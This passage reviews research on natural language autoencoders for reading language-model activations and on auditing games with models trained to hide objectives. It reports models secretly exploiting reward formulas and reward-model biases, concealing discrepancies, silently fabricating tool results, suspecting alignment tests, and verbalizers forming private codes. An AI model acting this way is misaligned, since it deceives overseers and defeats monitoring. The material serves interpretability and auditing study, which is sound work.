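They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and read the explanation at the line break. It mentioned a rabbit repeatedly, although the model had not yet written a word of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had already found, using attribution graphs, that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans this rhyme in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

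*x*′ = *x* + α‖*x*‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Opus's output is an independent check because it played no part in training the NLA to reconstruct activations. The result supports an effect claim, but the edit was large. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation, which is closer to an interchange intervention, did not change Opus's rhyme. The same replacement in Haiku 3.5 consistently produced "mouse", using an NLA trained on the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. The failure in Opus may therefore mean only that its NLA was trained on the wrong layer.

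The word "mouse" was also in the edited explanation, so the steering might have promoted that word without changing any plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus always gave an odd number when the formula was absent. When it was present, Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations mentioned both the reward and a suspicion that the exchange might be an alignment test.

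The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations taken at the end of the formula and steered the model with the average difference from five of these edits. Odd answers became more common, and random vectors had a weaker effect. The edit contained no instruction to choose odd numbers, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captures the model's belief about its situation, upstream of its choice of a number. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the model responds to the vector as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized.

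On an even weaker reading, the edit may only erase the reward. Δ subtracts "reward" as well as adding "penalty", and Opus gives odd numbers when it has no information about a reward. Erasing the reward would therefore be enough to bring back the odd answers, and a random vector is unlikely to erase it. To test this, the user could ask for an even number while the formula still rewards even ones. Opus should keep giving even numbers if the edit only erases the reward, but should switch to odd ones, against the user's request, if the edit makes it treat even numbers as penalized.

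The behavior was also fragile. How often Opus answered with an even number depended on the size of the reward in the formula, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

### Replies in Russian

The most practical success came from investigating an unexplained fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the message mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The autoencoder's explanations referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

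They then counted mentions of languages in the explanations for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The language the model switched to appeared early and persistently, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. The model seemed to have inferred from slight cues that the user was not a native English speaker. This suggested that the switching might come from training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply that somebody had forgotten to translate. A search of the training data found such examples.

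This check is more independent than steering, because the training data do not depend on how well the NLA works. It confirms a prediction the researchers probably would not have made without the explanations. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test more directly whether those examples caused the switching. The claim that the model represented the user as "really" Russian is less certain than the discovery of the faulty examples, because a state that merely meant "reply in Russian" could have produced the same mentions and led to the same search.

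In another case from the audit of Opus 4.6, the researchers checked the explanations against attribution graphs. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the explanations, the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. The graph confirmed this account, showing that an "ends in 91" feature outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone, but the graph did not test that interpretation.

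### False claims about the text

The explanation that helped redirect the rhyme also contained a quotation, "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", that appears nowhere in the prompt. Such inventions are called confabulations. To study them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out each claim about the text, judge whether it was true, and classify it by whether it concerned a theme, a named entity or a specific detail.

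Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA could get the subject right but refer to a chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage did not mention. Most false claims were at least related to the text in this way. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. But in reruns on three open models, Lek and colleagues found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved.

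The researchers also tested whether the reconstructor could be used to check the truth of claims in the explanations. They deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. On average, it grew more when they removed a true claim than a false one, so truth has some influence on the reward. But it also grew more when they removed a false claim that was related to the text than an unrelated one, so a verbalizer can earn reward for a false statement that is close to the truth. Both trends were too noisy to be of much use in judging any single claim.

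Repetition was a better guide. When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared in several explanations were more likely to be true. They therefore recommend reading explanations for recurring themes and giving little weight to details that appear only once. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement, adds that the company tries to corroborate findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. Reading for recurrence takes a lot of compute because each explanation is about 500 tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

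Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly by adding 50 training steps in which Claude Opus 4.8 judged each explanation against the text and likely continuations. The share of true claims rose substantially. When they applied a similar reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged, which made false claims easy to avoid. They also instructed the judge to neither reward nor penalize claims about "the model's inner state", because it could not check them.

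### Claims about the model's reasoning

Anthropic's measurements have the same gap. They cover claims about the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the results do not extend to claims about what the model is thinking. Suppose an NLA produces this explanation as the dealer's model denies the crash: "A buyer asks about a hatchback. The service record lists a collision. The assistant is concealing it." Anyone with the transcript can check the first two sentences. A safety case would cite the third, but the transcript cannot settle it, because the model may have overlooked the record.

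Repetition is also weaker evidence for the third sentence. Invented details tend to differ between explanations, so a detail that recurs probably comes from the activations. But if the warm start trained the verbalizer to describe every mismatch between an answer and a document as concealment, "concealing" would recur across tokens whether or not it was true.

Independent methods could help check an NLA's explanations, and one was available in each case study. Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are hardest to find for the behavior NLAs are most needed to detect. Researchers can plant a hidden objective in a test model and see whether an NLA helps an auditor find it, but with a model in ordinary use they don't know the right answer in advance. Nor can anyone directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested.

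## False explanations that pass the reconstruction test

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that a good reconstruction score does not support every sentence of an explanation, so sentences that nobody can check against the text may remain unsupported. A reconstructor only has to identify which activation an explanation refers to, which does not require information about what that activation does in the model. An explanation can therefore be sufficient for reconstruction without being faithful.

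### Identifying an activation and explaining it

The main example is an explanation with two clauses. The first identifies a state by the words it is active on, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The second characterizes what the state does by describing it as the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first clause already contains enough information to rebuild the vector, deleting the second would not lower the score. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt vector.

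Ablating the state could distinguish these versions. If the state softens bad news, ablating it should make the model's rejection letters blunter. If it estimates social class, ablating it should change how the model addresses different readers.

The argument also applies when both descriptions are true. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first hints at how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. The two descriptions would get the same score if the reconstructor recovered only Texas from each.

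One result seems to count against this argument. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations, the resulting vector made the model give more odd numbers. The swap could not have had this effect if words that characterize the state, such as "penalty", made no difference to the reconstruction.

Šekrst and Geld accept that characterizing words can move the reconstruction. They reply that the new word picks out a different region of activation space, and that the word affects the score only through this movement. The researchers determined separately whether the state in that region plays the role the word suggests, by steering the model and reading its answers.

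The reply is sound, but it supports a weaker claim than the two-clause example suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the identifying clause alone gives a squared error of 0.40. Adding "estimating the reader's social class" raises the error to 0.45, while adding either "deciding to soften bad news" or "following an instruction to be polite" lowers it to 0.38. The score is then evidence against the social class description, because activations that fit that description lie elsewhere, but it cannot distinguish softening bad news from following an instruction. So reconstruction can rule out descriptions that belong to very different activations, but it is weakest at distinguishing between rival descriptions of similar ones. "The assistant is concealing the crash" and "the assistant has overlooked the crash" may well be rivals of this kind, and a safety case would depend on the difference.

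In the deletion test on the Opus 4.6 NLA, true claims mattered most to the reconstruction and unrelated false claims mattered least, which fits this reading. Šekrst and Geld point out that one would expect this order if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text, since true claims are the closest on average. The test did not include characterizing clauses.

### Starting from false descriptions

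In Šekrst and Geld's example, the identifying clause is assumed to be true. An experiment from the summer of 2026 suggests that an explanation can pass the reconstruction test even when that clause is false. The researchers used Anthropic's published code to train several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the warm start.

They began with two harmless additions to Claude's descriptions, to see whether the verbalizer would repeat them. In the first, each description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." This is a famous demand of the Roman senator Cato, and it is very unlikely to describe anything in Qwen's activations. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added the sentence to its explanations, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps.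 Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

In the second version, Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. For example, it compared the momentum of an unfinished list to Carthage's merchant networks. This bias was harder to separate from the useful content, but it disappeared almost as quickly. After 100 steps, 9 percent of explanations mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6 percent did. At the end, 2 of 1,000 explanations still mentioned it, but neither expressed affection for it, and one was about graduates of Carthage College. These results are reassuring because they show that reinforcement learning can remove bias that came from the warm start when the bias doesn't help reconstruction.

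In the main experiment, Claude had to identify the features a model would use to predict the next words and then write something related but entirely false. One text advertised a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, and broke off at the word "wheat". Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century, and that "wheat" closed a digression about Japanese pottery. Claude didn't always make every statement false, and it nearly always quoted the text's last words correctly.

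Before reinforcement learning, a reconstructor trained on the false descriptions reached an FVE of only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one trained on Claude's honest guesses. Reinforcement learning closed nearly the whole gap. To find out whether the explanations had also become truer, the researchers ran both NLAs on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims and judged them against the text, with partial credit. The researchers called a claim "plausible" rather than "true" if it was true of the text, because nobody knew what the model had computed.

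| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberate falsehoods | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstruct activations about equally well, but one makes roughly ten times as many true claims as the other. Most of that difference comes from what Claude wrote before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning made the first NLA less truthful and made the second more truthful by less than one percentage point. The reconstruction scores alone could not have shown which NLA had learned from falsehoods.

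### The paragraph about the last token

Text that is more than 99 percent false can still lead to a good reconstruction, probably in part because the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true words. *Some observations about NLA explanations* describes explanations from the released NLA for Gemma 3 12B, covering 40,000 tokens from ordinary text and chats. Almost all of them have three parts. The first names the kind of document, the second quotes and explains some of the context, and the third discusses the final token. The post attributes this format to the warm-start prompt, which specifies an analysis of the last token at the end. Removing the third part harmed the reconstruction much more than removing the first two, which did little harm.

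The false-description experiment fits this explanation, because Claude still quoted the final words correctly in the false descriptions. For a text about strength training that broke off at "exer", both NLAs' outputs included that fragment, but most of the other details were wrong. The researchers also trained an NLA using only the last paragraph of Claude's descriptions, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 after fewer steps.

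In a quick follow-up, the verbalizer's warm start taught it to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of describing anything, but its quotations were mostly invented. After reinforcement learning, its FVE was also 0.67. For a text on paleo diet recipes, it wrote a passage about low-carbohydrate vegetarian cooking and ended with the right word fragment, "macaron". Explanations in at least three very different styles can therefore get nearly the same score.

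The researchers also consider a second reason, that the false statements may not be random. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about recipes and another about sports, the reconstructor can learn which kind goes with which activation. The two reasons are compatible, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

All of these results come from an NLA for one small and fairly old model, and that NLA was trained on 20,000 documents instead of Anthropic's 100,000. Larger NLAs do better. About 64 percent of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were true, although its FVE was only 0.61. But Lek and colleagues used a different judge on the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen and found that the text didn't support 92.6 percent of its claims, so the low figure for Qwen is not an accident of one team's training run. For the released NLAs of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B,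 about 76 percent of claims were unsupported.

These mostly false explanations still help a reader predict the text. A reader model that saw only the explanations from the released Qwen NLA picked the true continuation from ten candidates 98 percent of the time. In a rerun on Qwen, one explanation contained several invented names for a singer whose real name the text had just given, but a reader could still learn from it that the text was about somebody's real name. An explanation as a whole can therefore lead to correct predictions even when it contains false statements throughout, just as it can produce a good reconstruction.

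### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the score depends on individual claims. The method changes one claim in an explanation to a false alternative, leaves everything else alone, and rebuilds the activation again. Let *r* be the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the real activation, rescaled so that 0 is the level for mismatched pairs and 1 is a perfect match. For an explanation *z* and a claim *c*,

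drop(*c*) = *r*(*z*) − *r*(*z* with *c* flipped)

A claim counts as grounded if reconstruction quality drops by more than a threshold without it. "Grounded" means only that the reconstruction depends on the claim, whether or not the claim is true.

One model that Dingeto tried as an editor produced valid edits only 68 percent of the time. It also often rewrote the surrounding words, which made claims look about seven times as likely to be grounded as they were. The editor Dingeto used for the final results made valid edits 99 percent of the time.

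On the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, explanations had an average *r* of 0.84, a rescaled cosine that isn't comparable with an FVE of 0.70. Of 1,517 specific claims that a language model picked out as important, about 2 percent were grounded (4.2 percent with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6 percent with a threshold of 0.10). So for nearly all of these claims, the verbalizer would have received almost the same reward for saying something else.

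The 2 percent figure is a lower bound, because the test misses claims that matter. Dingeto ran a related check on a topic known to be in the activations, and the check recovered the topic in only 28 percent of cases. Repetition may explain some of these misses. If an explanation mentions Korea four times, flipping one mention leaves three others for the reconstructor to use.

Another experiment shows how much specific details can affect reconstruction. On an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B, replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation at once lowered the FVE by 0.22, while rewriting the topics and style but keeping the names lowered it by only 0.07. On Anthropic's released NLAs, the drops were 0.39 and 0.10. In one explanation, changing Bing Maps to a Stripe payment and Redmond to Austin lowered the FVE by 0.89, although a judge had found that around 90 percent of such details were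 false.

This result is compatible with Dingeto's conclusion that the score depends on the general gist if false details matter as a group, by pointing to a subject, and hardly matter one by one. Paraphrasing an explanation kept 89 percent of its score, while masking the content words left 4 percent. Names also contribute to the gist. "Bing Maps" and "Redmond" together suggest software and Microsoft, even if the text mentions neither. Swapping both names removes that suggestion, but changing only one detail usually does not.

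Some of the details may not be available to the verbalizer. Dingeto trained probes on the same activations, and after correcting for guessing, the probes recovered the gist 18 percent of the time and specific facts about 6 percent of the time. A verbalizer that has learned to name a person in every explanation must therefore often guess.

### Private codes

Dingeto also found a different failure, in which the reconstructor relies on words that are false. To study it, Dingeto built short stories from a template, so that their content was known exactly. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, chosen at random. A small model learned to write these stories, and an NLA learned to explain the small model's activation at a point after the first three items and before the last two.

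In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. In the NLA's explanation, she is at a market with a mirror and will go on to paint. The reconstruction scored 0.94. Flipping the true claim, Mia's name, lowered the score by just 0.01. Flipping "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered it by 0.10 to 0.14, so the reconstruction depended on three false claims.

Dingeto calls such wording a private code. The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so if "mirror" happens to coincide with a certain kind of activation, both can learn to use the word for that kind. The reconstruction can then succeed even if the word is false as a description. "Paint" is an especially clear example. The activity is random and comes later in the story, so the activation could not contain it, and the word must have stood for something else.

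Such codes appeared in all five runs of ordinary training. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto gave the explanations to a second reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output. For items with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True claims stayed grounded, whereas they should have become less grounded too if the second reconstructor had just been worse.

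This swap can catch something that the tests on the Claude NLAs might miss. Paraphrasing, shuffling or translating an explanation would break a code that relied on word order or spelling. But a paraphrase would still mention the mirror, and the French "miroir" may work as well as "mirror". So the small losses in those tests don't show that the reconstructor relies on true statements.

It isn't clear how common private codes are in large NLAs. A code is easy to learn in the template stories because they use only a few dozen words, and Dingeto attributes the released Qwen NLA's failure mostly to missing details rather than codes. However, Denamganaï found signs of a code in one of two open models by swapping between families of NLAs. The NLA that started from false descriptions would also be a good candidate for a swap test. If the honest NLA's reconstructor could not recover the activations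 from its explanations, the falsehoods would be a private code. Otherwise, the correct final tokens would be the more likely reason that the false explanations pass the reconstruction test.

### Rewards for truer words

The most direct fix is to also reward the verbalizer for details that match the source text. The researcher who ran the name-swapping experiment added a second term to the reward, the share of names and numbers in an explanation that also appear in the source text. If an explanation mentions Jake and the number 17, and only Jake is in the text, the share is one half. Over 800 more training steps, this share rose from 12 to 42 percent, while the FVE barely changed, going from 0.413 to 0.419. Model judges rated the new explanations better about 84 percent of the time.

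So the false names were not necessary for reconstruction. The verbalizer's only input is the activation, so to triple its share of correct names, it must have either decoded some of them from the activation or learned to leave out low-confidence names. The reward doesn't distinguish between these. It also counts only exact matches, so "Jake is alive" and "Jake is dead" earn the same reward. The experiment covers a single model.

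This repair makes the verbalizer's words more accurate, at least where they can be checked against a text. Like Bazzani and Mossing's reward for accuracy, it cannot teach the verbalizer to characterize a state correctly. It could even make claims about the model's inner state more persuasive, because a reader who has confirmed the names may then trust the sentence about concealment.

Rewarding groundedness works less well. Dingeto tried two ways of training the released verbalizer to make claims on which the reconstruction depends. Both raised the reward, but only by changing how the verbalizer structured its sentences. An independent check found no more grounded claims than before. Having a judge choose the best of five explanations lowered the share of false claims only from 75 to 69 percent.

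Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction itself. Their four-point example had shown that correct but partial information can earn nothing under the ordinary reward. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation:

*x*ₜ = *a x* + *b* ε, with *a*² + *b*² = 1

Here ε is random noise. The reconstructor has to predict the noise, which amounts to recovering *x*, and the verbalizer's reward is

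reward = −½ ∫ (average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²) dλ

where ε̂ is the prediction and λ = log(*a*²/*b*²) runs from almost pure noise to an almost clean copy.

To see why this helps, suppose the true activation in the four-point example is (1, 0), *a* is 0.6, and the noisy copy is (0.6, 0.6). That point is equally close to the scaled versions of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the best guess gives them equal weight and has a squared error of 0.62. An explanation that rules out the vertical directions eliminates (0, 1), and the error falls to 0.24. Partial information now earns a reward, so the verbalizer gains less by guessing at a specific claim.

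The table compares Flow-NLAs with ordinary NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained for the same models. A claim counts as unsupported if the text contradicts it or doesn't back it up. Accuracy is how often a reader of the explanation correctly classified the text.

| Model | Unsupported claims, ordinary | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Flow-NLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
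| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's explanations are truer than ordinary ones, about as informative, and contain fewer writing defects, but well over half of their claims are still unsupported. During training, the share of unsupported claims stayed close to its level after the warm start or fell below it, whereas under the ordinary reward it rose by up to 11 points. The method thus mainly prevents reinforcement learning from making explanations worse. Lek and colleagues warn that the new reward still favors whatever predicts the activation and doesn't guarantee that explanations are supported by the text or faithful to the model's mechanism. They also note that the runs differed in ways other than the reward, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement.

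### Checking a claim by editing it

Šekrst and Geld propose a check on finished explanations that requires no change to the training. A researcher edits a characterizing clause and runs both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score never supported the clause, and the researcher marks it as unverified. If it does change, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and sees whether the behavior changes as the clause predicts. Šekrst and Geld also propose printing identifying and characterizing clauses in separate fields, so that readers can see which part the score applies to.

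This check can expose a false explanation, though it doesn't make the explanations any truer. It takes little extra work because the reconstructor already exists. It has the same weakness as the experiment on rewards, which is that the model may only be reacting to the content of the edit. Changing "concealing the crash" to "reporting the crash" might make the dealer's model mention the crash even if it had simply overlooked the record before.

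### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto's own proposal changes the model under study. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers to the model during training. Each reads the activation at a chosen layer and predicts a fact that researchers can check, such as whether a certain word occurred in the last 64 tokens. The model trains on the sum

loss = text prediction loss + *w* × classifier loss

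where *w* sets the weight of the second part. The model therefore has to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. The targets have to come from outside the model. When Dingeto instead trained the model to bring its activations closer to their own reconstructions, the facts that the reconstructor had missed disappeared from the activations.

In the template stories, RECAP nearly eliminated the problem. New probes identified the chosen items perfectly, and new NLAs output them correctly almost every time. No private codes appeared in any run. The model's loss on predicting text rose by only 0.001 nats.

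The results were more mixed for Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model. With 64 chosen words, new probes detected the words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. The share of words that the NLA stated correctly rose from 6 to 44 percent, so more than half were still false. Larger reconstructors and a direct reward for truth didn't raise the share, even though probes could read the information.

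RECAP is therefore better at exposing false claims than at preventing them. An auditor can compare each claim about a chosen word with the probe's reading. The probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965 (0.823 without RECAP), and it caught 93 percent of the false ones. Dingeto then replaced a true word in each explanation with an absent word, choosing the one that kept the reconstruction score highest. These edits avoided about 87 percent of the drop in score that a random false word would have caused, so the score was nearly useless for detecting them. The probe still detected them with an AUROC of 0.95, while the probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance. Editing an explanation doesn't change the activation, so the probe's reading stays the same.

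This protection covers only the chosen words, and RECAP gave no advantage on others (0.66 against 0.70). Most of the benefit also disappeared within 250 steps when Dingeto trained the model further without the classifiers, though applying them at every tenth step preserved much of it. A fact that can be read from the activations may still play no part in the model's behavior, since changing the activations that held the chosen content barely altered the output.

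For the car dealer's model, a developer could use RECAP to keep "the service record lists a crash" readable by a probe. If an NLA then described the record as clean, the probe would reveal the mistake. Doing the same for "the assistant is concealing the crash" would require training examples in which researchers already know whether the model is concealing something, and they can't learn that from a service record.

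## Audits of models with a deliberately planted objective

Researchers know what a model is concealing if they trained it to conceal it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used this idea in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). In their auditing game, one team plants an objective in a model, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is.

### A model that exploits its grader

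The planted objective involves reward models. In a common training method, a language model writes answers, a reward model scores them in place of human raters, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. Reward models have biases, so they sometimes give high scores to answers people don't want. A language model with information about these biases could exploit them on purpose.

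Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired this objective. Its developers first trained it on text that included invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others could do harm, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Auditors have to find the one objective that explains why the model puts chocolate in every recipe, asks for tips and breaks coding conventions.

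The other five biases tested whether the planting had worked, because a model that had only learned 47 separate habits would not be expected to show them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B and found that training on some biases also made the model exploit the held-out ones. This is good evidence for a common objective, but the developers still have to infer what that objective is, even though they know exactly what they trained the model on. It might be to get high scores, or to imitate the AI systems that the documents describe.

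### How the first auditors won

Three of the four teams in the original game found the objective. Some of their methods avoided the assistant character, which had learned not to reveal it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Marks's team had the model write the user's next message, and 1.2 percent of samples revealed something about reward-model biases. When the model continued a third-person text about why "the assistant" was behaving strangely, 11.4 percent of samples did. Both methods failed almost completely on the Llama version, so a developer can't rely on them.

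Human auditors can test a given model only once, because afterwards they know its planted objective. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* introduced an AI agent that could repeat the audit many times. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. Success depended on interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data.

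Both tools depended on the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with an SAE trained without the documents. The SAE may therefore have worked as a complicated way of searching for incriminating text. Anthropic points out that in a real audit, the data responsible for a bad motive might be extremely rare, or no specific data might be responsible.

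### The rerun with natural language autoencoders

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the Haiku variant to a new agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original game. They trained an NLA and a new SAE on generic text without the Oxford documents. The agent could always talk to the variant, and the researchers varied which other tools it had.

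A report counted as a success if it established that the model knew its odd behaviors exploited documented biases of reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, after two of the researchers had graded 22 by hand and adjusted the rubric until Claude's verdicts matched theirs. They also added a clause that gave more credit for evidence from inside the model. This change was reasonable because the old rubric had favored evidence from training data, but it meant a report could succeed by citing NLA explanations without confirming them another way.

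Without access to the training data, agents with the NLA won 12 to 15 percent of the time, and agents without it won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. By the formula for explanation utility that Barez and colleagues propose, the explanations were worth at least nine points. (The 13 percent from 2025 isn't comparable, because the agent and its tools were different.)

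In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's explanations throughout the answer, and found the behavior described as one of the "known reward model biases". Mentions of these biases were most common at the token that opens the assistant's turn. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The NLA helped agents see what the odd behaviors had in common, but it didn't help them find many more.

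The NLA did not help agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training. These agents searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents did worse when they could search all the training data, because they expected the cause to lie in the later stages and mostly looked there.

### What a win is evidence for

The game judges an explanation by whether it leads an investigating agent to a known truth. Suppose an explanation reads: "A food blog from Vermont. The answer adds chocolate, a known reward model bias. The recipe serves twelve." If the blog and the twelve servings are false, two of the three sentences are wrong, but the agent can still win by ignoring Vermont and asking the model for more recipes to test the second sentence. The game is therefore easier to pass than a count of true claims, but in one respect it is harder than the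 reconstruction test, because false claims waste the agent's time and can lead it to investigate the wrong motive.

A win doesn't show that the winning sentence came from the activation. The researchers built the verbalizer from the Haiku variant itself, as they would in a real audit, so it had already been trained on the Oxford documents. When it received an activation about chocolate, it might have mentioned the study because of that training. The hint would help an auditor either way, but the sentence would be a correct content claim about the activation only if the activation contained the idea. One could test this by running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 that is writing a chocolate recipe. If it still mentioned reward models, the idea would be coming from the verbalizer.

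Some evidence counts against the memory explanation. NLAs trained on a later layer of the same model mentioned specific biases but not reward models, which a verbalizer working only from memory should have mentioned there too. NLAs can also reveal planted content they have never encountered. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on 12 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalizers came from the original models, so they could not have learned the words, yet their explanations contained the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. A verbalizer may sometimes have guessed the word from the hints in the conversation.

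A weakness of the rerun is that its win rate of 12 to 15 percent depended partly on already knowing which layer to examine. The researchers trained their NLA just before the model's midpoint because an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor who knew nothing about the model might have chosen a layer two-thirds of the way through, as the researchers usually did for Claude. Given the result for the later layer, that auditor would probably have missed the motive.

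### When an audit finds nothing

An agent that misses a planted motive about 85 percent of the time provides little reassurance when it finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a motive like this one, and suppose the agent never raises a false alarm. After one run that finds nothing, the probability is

0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.46

With the pooled agents of 2025, which missed the motive 58 percent of the time, it would fall to about 0.37. Repeating the audit helps only if the runs fail for different reasons. Ten independent runs would all miss about 20 percent of the time (0.85¹⁰), but ten runs that share an NLA from the wrong layer could all miss for that reason.

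The 85 percent figure overstates how often an agent would tell an auditor that nothing is wrong, because an agent also lost if it reported the chocolate and the tips but not their cause. A developer who read such a report would have reason to keep looking.

The game also can't measure false alarms, because every target has a hidden motive. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign models. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and two benign models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

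### Smaller tasks with known answers

A full audit takes a lot of work and yields a single win or loss. In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing published smaller tasks that resemble parts of an audit and have checkable answers. These include the latent-knowledge tasks, such as working out a blogger's age group from the explanations.

Another task is about why a model made a mistake. Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the right answer, then one with the square next to a wrong answer. If it chose the marked answer but answered correctly once the researchers removed the square, the square had misled it. If it gave the same wrong answer both times, the square made no difference. A judge then read the NLA's explanation at the last square and estimated which of the two had happened. The judge's estimate is a counterfactual claim, the top rung of Pearl's ladder,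 and rerunning the model without the square shows whether it is right.

The silent fabrication task is closer to the hatchback example. Qwen had to look up a record or check a status with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases in which it reliably made up an answer without disclosing this. They then looked for phrases such as "mock license records" in explanations of the invented passage. Such phrases appeared in only about 1 percent of explanations when Qwen had fabricated nothing. They are evidence that the activation distinguishes invented from real information, though they don't show that the model intends to deceive. The results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this task to compare NLAs.

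The verbalizer in Bazzani and Mossing's improved NLA receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, which should make the choice of layer less important. It also receives a learned summary of the activations at earlier tokens, and a short final phase of training rewards accurate claims. The improved NLA did better on most tasks, but not at judging whether the hint had misled the model or at identifying a blogger's age group. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

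They also tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text, because explaining every token of a long transcript takes too much compute. Averaging over longer stretches made fabrications easier to find, up to the length of the invented passage, but made secret words harder to find. Secret words appear in the explanations mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, so averaging dilutes the signal. An auditor would therefore have to guess how much text a suspicious state spans before choosing how much to average over.

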